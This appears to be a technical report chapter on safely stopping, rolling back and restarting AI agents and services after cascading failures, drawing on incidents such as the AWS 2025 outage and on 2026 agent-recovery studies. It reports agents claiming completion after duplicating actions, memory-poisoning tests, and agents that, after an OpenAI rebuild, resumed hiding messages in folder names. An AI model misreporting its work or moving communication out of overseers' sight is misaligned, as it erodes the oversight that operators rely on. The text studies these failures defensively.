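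A frozen agent can block other programs. An agent that is changing a customer's record normally locks it so that nobody else can change it. If the agent freezes while holding the lock, every other program that needs the record has to wait, and if those programs retry, the load grows. Locks should expire after a set time, and the system should then automatically reverse the half-finished change.

Undoing a system's actions is the riskiest choice when nobody understands the fault. Knight Capital's staff removed new code from the servers where it was working, which spread the fault to those servers. An agent that reverses its own steps relies on its own record of them, which may be wrong. Before a large reversal, it makes sense to reverse one case and check the result.

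When a system hands over its work, the person who takes it on needs both time and information. If a company stops 1,000 agents at once and each unfinished task takes an employee ten minutes, its employees have about 167 hours of extra work. The company could instead stop assigning new tasks, let the harmless tasks finish and hand over only the rest. Information matters as much as time. The captain of Lion Air flight 610 handed over control without passing on what the first officer most needed to know.

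### Actions that nobody can undo

Some actions can't be undone. An agent can't unsend an e-mail that someone has read or recover a deleted file that had no backup. Others can be only partly undone. If an agent publishes a password, the company can cancel it, but people may already have used it to see private information. If an agent charges a customer by mistake, the company can refund the money, but the customer's rent payment may already have bounced.

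Whether an action can be reversed often depends on how the system is designed. Suppose a company needs 20 minutes to notice a fault and stop an agent. If the payment system holds every payment for 30 minutes, staff can still cancel all the payments the faulty agent has made. If it holds them for only ten minutes, those made in the first ten minutes will already have gone out. Similarly, a system can move deleted files to a folder and erase them only after 30 days. Holds also delay legitimate actions, so they suit payments to suppliers better than replies to people locked out of their accounts.

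With these holds in place, freezing the agent must also pause their timers. Otherwise its pending payments will still go out as each hold expires.

### Who may order the stop

The day after the Cruise crash, engineers and safety staff asked whether the whole fleet should stop until they had a fix. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and chief operating officer Gil West decided that the data did not justify stopping the fleet, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare event. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the crash.

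The decision not to ground the cars had some merit. Cruise counted the crash as its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles, and if its cars were safer than human drivers, grounding them would also have led to injuries. But Cruise's record may have been worse than that. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing note of the US road safety agency's investigation, counts three collisions in which Cruise vehicles injured pedestrians, although it may cover different dates or vehicles.

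Cruise could also have restricted its cars without stopping the whole fleet. In November it recalled the software on 950 cars and said that, with the update, the taxi would have stayed where it was. On 3 October, a temporary order for cars to stay still after every collision would have removed the same danger and kept them in service. The cars would have blocked more lanes, but collisions are rare enough for staff to deal with each one. People who can only stop everything or nothing will tend to wait for more evidence, so designers should give them ways to stop only part of what a system does.

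The people who most need to stop a system may not work for the company that runs it. During the power cut, San Francisco's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and in one case emergency workers waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo blamed the delays on the same surge of requests that had stranded its cars. An order to stop or move away needs a channel that stays open when everything else is overloaded. City officials now expect Waymo to obey emergency geofences, SFCTA reports. These are map boundaries marking emergency scenes that driverless cars must stay out of, so nobody has to call about each car.

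A reliable way to stop a software agent is to cut off its access to the systems it acts on. If an operator cancels an agent's access to the payment system, the payments stop whether or not the agent has understood the order to stop. This has all the drawbacks of a freeze, so it works better as a last resort if a gentler order to finish the current task fails.

When more people can stop a system, it is less likely to be stopped too late but more likely to be stopped by mistake. If 1,000 employees can each order a stop, and each does so by mistake once in ten years, the company will have about two mistaken stops a week. That is acceptable if each stop pauses one agent for ten minutes, but ruinous if each shuts down the whole service. It therefore seems sensible to let anyone order a small, easily reversed stop, and to reserve large ones for a few people who are always on duty.

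Stopping a system safely also takes practice. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that, after the power cut, Koopman argued that regulators should demand proof that driverless fleets can cope with an earthquake. A company that runs agents can hold a drill on a copy of its system by ordering a stop at the busiest hour, then counting the half-finished tasks, the unreleased locks and the payments that still went out.

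## Restarting safely and removing what the cascade left behind

Work piles up while a system is stopped, and the system can fail again if it takes on the whole backlog at once. Repairing the original fault doesn't prevent this, because the backlog alone may keep the system overloaded, as in the metastable failures described earlier.

### Hours to repair, most of a day to recover: Amazon, 19–20 October 2025

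Late on 19 October 2025, programs lost contact with DynamoDB, a database service that Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs in northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces this to the software that keeps the database's internet addresses up to date. Three copies of a program do this job independently, so that one can fail safely. One copy checked that its list of addresses was the latest, but then fell so far behind that it wrote the list over a newer one. Another copy then deleted the old list as out of date, which removed every address for the service. The software could not repair the empty record, so engineers did it by hand.

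| Time (PDT) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | The address record became empty. |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers traced the fault to the address records. |
| 2:25 a.m. | They had restored the records, but the program that manages AWS's servers got stuck on its backlog. |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limited incoming work and began restarting some of that program's machines. |
| 5:28 a.m. | Customers could start new servers again, within limits. |
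| 6:21 a.m. | The system that sends network settings to servers slowed down under its own backlog. |
| 10:36 a.m. | Network settings were arriving at normal speed. |
| 11:23 a.m. | Engineers began to relax the limits. |
| 1:50 p.m. | Starting new servers worked normally. |

The repair took 2 hours and 37 minutes, and the server service needed another 11 hours and 25 minutes to recover.

The managing program holds a lease on each physical server, a temporary claim that it has to keep renewing. Renewal depends on the database, so leases ran out during the outage. When the database came back, the program tried to renew a huge number of them. The attempts took so long that they timed out, and the program then queued new ones. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no prepared procedure for it. Engineers tried several remedies before they limited incoming work and restarted machines. The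 restarts helped because they emptied the queues.

Once servers could start again, the delayed network settings overwhelmed the next system, even though AWS was still limiting new requests. Some new servers went into service before their settings arrived, so they alternately failed and passed health checks. This overloaded the checking system, and an automatic safeguard took more capacity out of service. Engineers switched the safeguard off at 9:36 a.m., which returned the healthy machines to service.

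At 5:28 a.m., the number of successful server starts would have looked encouraging, but testing whether a new server could exchange data would have better shown whether the next system was keeping up. AWS doesn't publish the size of the backlogs or the limits it set, so outsiders can't calculate whether a slower reopening would have ended the outage sooner. AWS plans to limit incoming work based on queue length and to test the managing program's recovery regularly.

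### How long a backlog takes to clear

Let *B* be the number of waiting requests, μ the number a service can handle per second, and λ the number that arrive per second. (Here λ means arrivals, not further failures as it did earlier.) The backlog shrinks by μ − λ every second, so it clears in

*B* / (μ − λ)

Take a service that can handle 50 requests a second and normally receives 40. If it stops for an hour and every request waits, *B* is 144,000. Clearing the backlog takes 144,000 / (50 − 40) = 14,400 seconds, or four hours. The time depends heavily on how close to capacity the service normally runs:

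| Normal load, as a share of capacity | Time to clear the backlog from a one-hour stop |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 90% | 9 hours |
| 95% | 19 hours |

Retries can make the backlog permanent. If callers time out and send every request twice, 80 requests arrive each second, and the backlog grows by 30 a second, or 108,000 an hour, until someone cuts the arrivals.

A safer restart of the same service could go like this:

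1. Limit arrivals to 10 a second, and count retries towards the limit.
2. Clear the queue. Discard requests whose callers have given up, but keep those that still matter, such as payment orders. If 24,000 remain, they clear in 24,000 / (50 − 10) = 600 seconds, or ten minutes.
3. Raise the limit to 20, then 30, then 40. Before each increase, require that the queue is empty and that 99% of answers have arrived in time for ten minutes, both here and in any system that receives work from this one.
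4. If either measurement fails, return to the previous limit.

Suppose the service accepts 10 requests a second for the first ten minutes while it clears the queue. If the queue is then empty, the service can accept 20 a second for ten minutes and 30 a second for another ten, returning to 40 a second after half an hour. Most of the time saved comes from discarding work that nobody is waiting for. The service also turns away about 36,000 requests in that half hour, and each refusal should include a random time to try again so that the retries are spread out.

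Engineers should watch the service longest after the last increase, because it then has the least spare capacity. At 40 requests a second it has room for only 10 more, compared with 40 more at 10 requests a second, so it takes four times as long to absorb the same disturbance. A freshly restarted service may also handle fewer than 50 a second until its caches fill up, so engineers should measure μ again.

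Some work can wait longer than the rest. During its outage, AWS held back background jobs in Lambda, a service that runs customers' code, so that requests that someone was waiting on could go first. It cleared the backlog later that day.

### What a stopped agent leaves behind

An AI agent leaves more than a queue. Restarting its program removes none of the following:

| Leftover | How it can do harm after a restart | What to do first |
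|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | The agent reads a false claim again | Remove the claim and anything that rests only on it |
| Shared files | Other agents find its notes or tools | Move them where no agent can read them |
| Credentials | A new agent uses access that an old one obtained | Cancel them and issue new ones |
| Half-finished transactions | The agent repeats a payment that went through | Compare its records with the payment service's |
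| Work built on a false premise | People and other agents rely on it | Find and correct it |

The last of these often takes the most work. Suppose agents have written 2,000 price offers since an outdated exchange rate entered the system. If nobody knows which offers used it, someone has to check them all, which takes 100 hours at three minutes each. If the system recorded the rate behind each offer and only 300 used the old one, the job takes 15 hours.

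### Did the payment go through?

When a request times out, the agent can't tell whether the request or only the reply was lost. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on this problem in 25,930 runs with simulated services for billing, e-mail and similar tasks. When the strongest models were told to do everything exactly once and could look up what had happened, they repeated an action in only 0.5% of runs. But if the first request was still on its way when they checked, they repeated it in 56% of runs, because they found no record of it and tried again.

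Li proves that an agent can't reliably prevent duplicate payments by checking whether a request went through before resending it. Suppose an agent always finishes within ten minutes, and two payment requests time out. One is lost, and the other will arrive after 20 minutes. To finish its task, the agent has to resend the lost payment within ten minutes. It can't tell the two requests apart in that time, so it also resends the delayed one, and the customer pays twice. Waiting helps only if the agent knows the longest possible delay. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour worked less well than changing the service.

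An idempotency key is a code the agent attaches to a request so that the service carries it out only once, however many times it arrives. When every service accepted these keys, the share of runs with a repeated action fell from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining cases, the agent had either sent its first attempt without a key or changed the key when it tried again.

Results look much worse with weaker models and blind retries. In *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), two small open models completed 83.5% of tasks when nothing went wrong. When a reply got lost, they recovered in only 46.7% of the tasks they could otherwise do. In some of these runs, the researchers' software automatically retried failed requests, so the 46.7% reflects the retry method as well as the models. Keys prevented every duplicate on the three tasks where the service checked them, but had no effect where the service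 ignored them.

After a cascade, the agent's own account is poor evidence of what it did. In 90% of the runs where an agent had repeated an action, it reported the task as completed. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that the final state can also look right despite an extra action that nobody can reverse, such as a second e-mail. Staff therefore need the outside service's full history.

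### Rolling an agent back

Many agent toolkits save checkpoints, which are copies of an agent's state to restore after a failure. How much of the state is restored depends on what the checkpoint covers. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) restored agents in 1,735 runs with five toolkits. In 67.2% of the runs, some internal state that mattered to the task did not return to its saved version. This never happened with E2B, which saves the whole virtual machine, but it happened in 84% of runs with the other four.

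Restoring a checkpoint, even a complete one, does not reverse a payment. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that restored agents repeated a completed payment in 10 out of 10 trials because they gave it a new reference number. Agents that were not restored never repeated the payment. The system should therefore store each reference number outside the state it rolls back.

For actions in the outside world, the usual method is compensation, in which each action has a counteraction. If an agent orders a part and then books a courier to deliver it, the system cancels the courier first and then the order. *POLAR* (2026) describes two such systems. SagaLLM prepares the counteractions in advance and runs them in reverse order, while STRATUS gives the job to a separate undo agent. Counteractions can also fail, for instance when the courier has already left. *Robust Agent Compensation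 (RAC)* (2026) returns an error in that case, which is safer than reporting that the rollback succeeded.

Rollback also fails when the mistake was made before the checkpoint or is part of the instructions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it. Agents or their software tried to recover in 34 runs, but no attempt fully removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false assumption behind it.

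That last result sounds bleaker than it is, because the sample contains only failures, so it probably excludes runs that recovered fully. An AI model did the classification, and nobody reran the agents to test whether a restore would have worked. Hardly any of the runs changed an outside system, so they provide little evidence about payments or deleted files.

*AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent and its environment together but keeps notes from earlier attempts to help it avoid repeating mistakes. This should help when the notes are right, but a false conclusion in them would survive the rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that systems increasingly detect wrong information but seldom undo its consequences, and that methods for rolling back several agents together are largely missing.

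### Cleaning an agent's memory

Deleting a false memory may not be enough, because the agent may already have used it to write other memories or make plans. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of repairing this damage in 150 test cases from shopping, travel and customer support. The paper's own method follows the records of what the agent used for each step. It deletes the faulty memory, keeps later steps that have other support, and redoes the rest only where they affect the final answer.

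The researchers measured how often the repaired agent gave the right answer, and how often a repaired case failed again when the agent restarted with the cleaned memory. Multiplying the first rate by one minus the second gives the share of cases that were right both times.

| Repair | Right answer after repair | Repaired cases that failed again | Right both times | Good memories kept | Model calls per case |
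|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the memories the agent had used | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19% | 78.9% | 4 |
| Erase all memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 0% | 4 |
| Ask a model to plan the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 100% | 10 |
| Follow the records, redo selected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 100% | 6 |
| Follow the records, redo nearly all steps | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 100% | 24 |

The selective method gives the most correct answers at first, but asking a model does slightly better over both runs. After a cascade, redoing nearly everything seems worth four times as many model calls, because a failure that returns could start the cascade again. Redoing steps is only safe, though, if they don't send payments or messages a second time.

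The main results come from GPT-4o, an old model. Each repair method also received a list of the faulty memories, which engineers rarely have after a real incident. In these 150 cases, the selective method never removed a memory derived from a faulty one, so the test shows little about errors that have spread through many memories.

Agents that have to find the bad memories themselves often delete good ones too. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MemSecBench*, planted harmful instructions in the memories of 24 agent set-ups, then asked the agents to clean up. On average, the agents removed the harmful instruction in 86.3% of the cases where it had taken hold, but they also kept all the necessary good memories in only 56.1%. With the same model (GPT-5.5) and memory system, the success rate was 93% in one agent program and 24% in another. A company therefore has to test its own combination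 of model, memory system and agent program, and should copy the memory before anyone cleans it.

Records of where each memory came from make the search easier. In a test of seven clean-up methods, *memorywire* (2026) found that deleting everything from untrusted sources worked best, scoring 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.036 for software that scans for suspicious content. The test used planted attacks and the paper's own record format. In an accidental cascade, the false claim may come from a trusted colleague or agent, and deleting by source would then miss it or remove much good information. *MemAudit* (2026) ranks memories by how much they seem to have influenced the failure. It worked well in its own tests, but an adapted version repaired only 32% of the cases in the comparison by Wang, Yu and colleagues.

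### Checks before the restart

Before restarting, engineers should be able to answer three questions.

1. Is the cause gone? AWS switched off its address software worldwide until it could fix the flaw, although the software had failed in only one region. If nobody has found the cause, the agents can restart with permission to read but not to change anything.
2. Are the leftovers gone? One test is to give a fresh agent the cleaned memory and files, then set it the task that went wrong.
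3. Would the same conditions produce the same behaviour? Engineers can recreate the conditions in an isolated copy of the system and see what the agents do. OpenAI reports that after its July rebuild, agents were soon exchanging messages again, this time by hiding them in folder names.

One clean run is weak evidence that an agent won't repeat the harmful behaviour. When Wu and colleagues replayed agents from the same checkpoint, 67.7% of the runs took a meaningfully different path. It takes 299 clean runs to be 95% confident that an agent repeats the behaviour less than 1% of the time.

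A company that runs 1,000 agents can also readmit them in steps, as it would with requests, starting with 10, then 100, then the rest. Before each increase, it should monitor the running agents for a set time to check that they are finishing useful work and that none has repeated the original behaviour.
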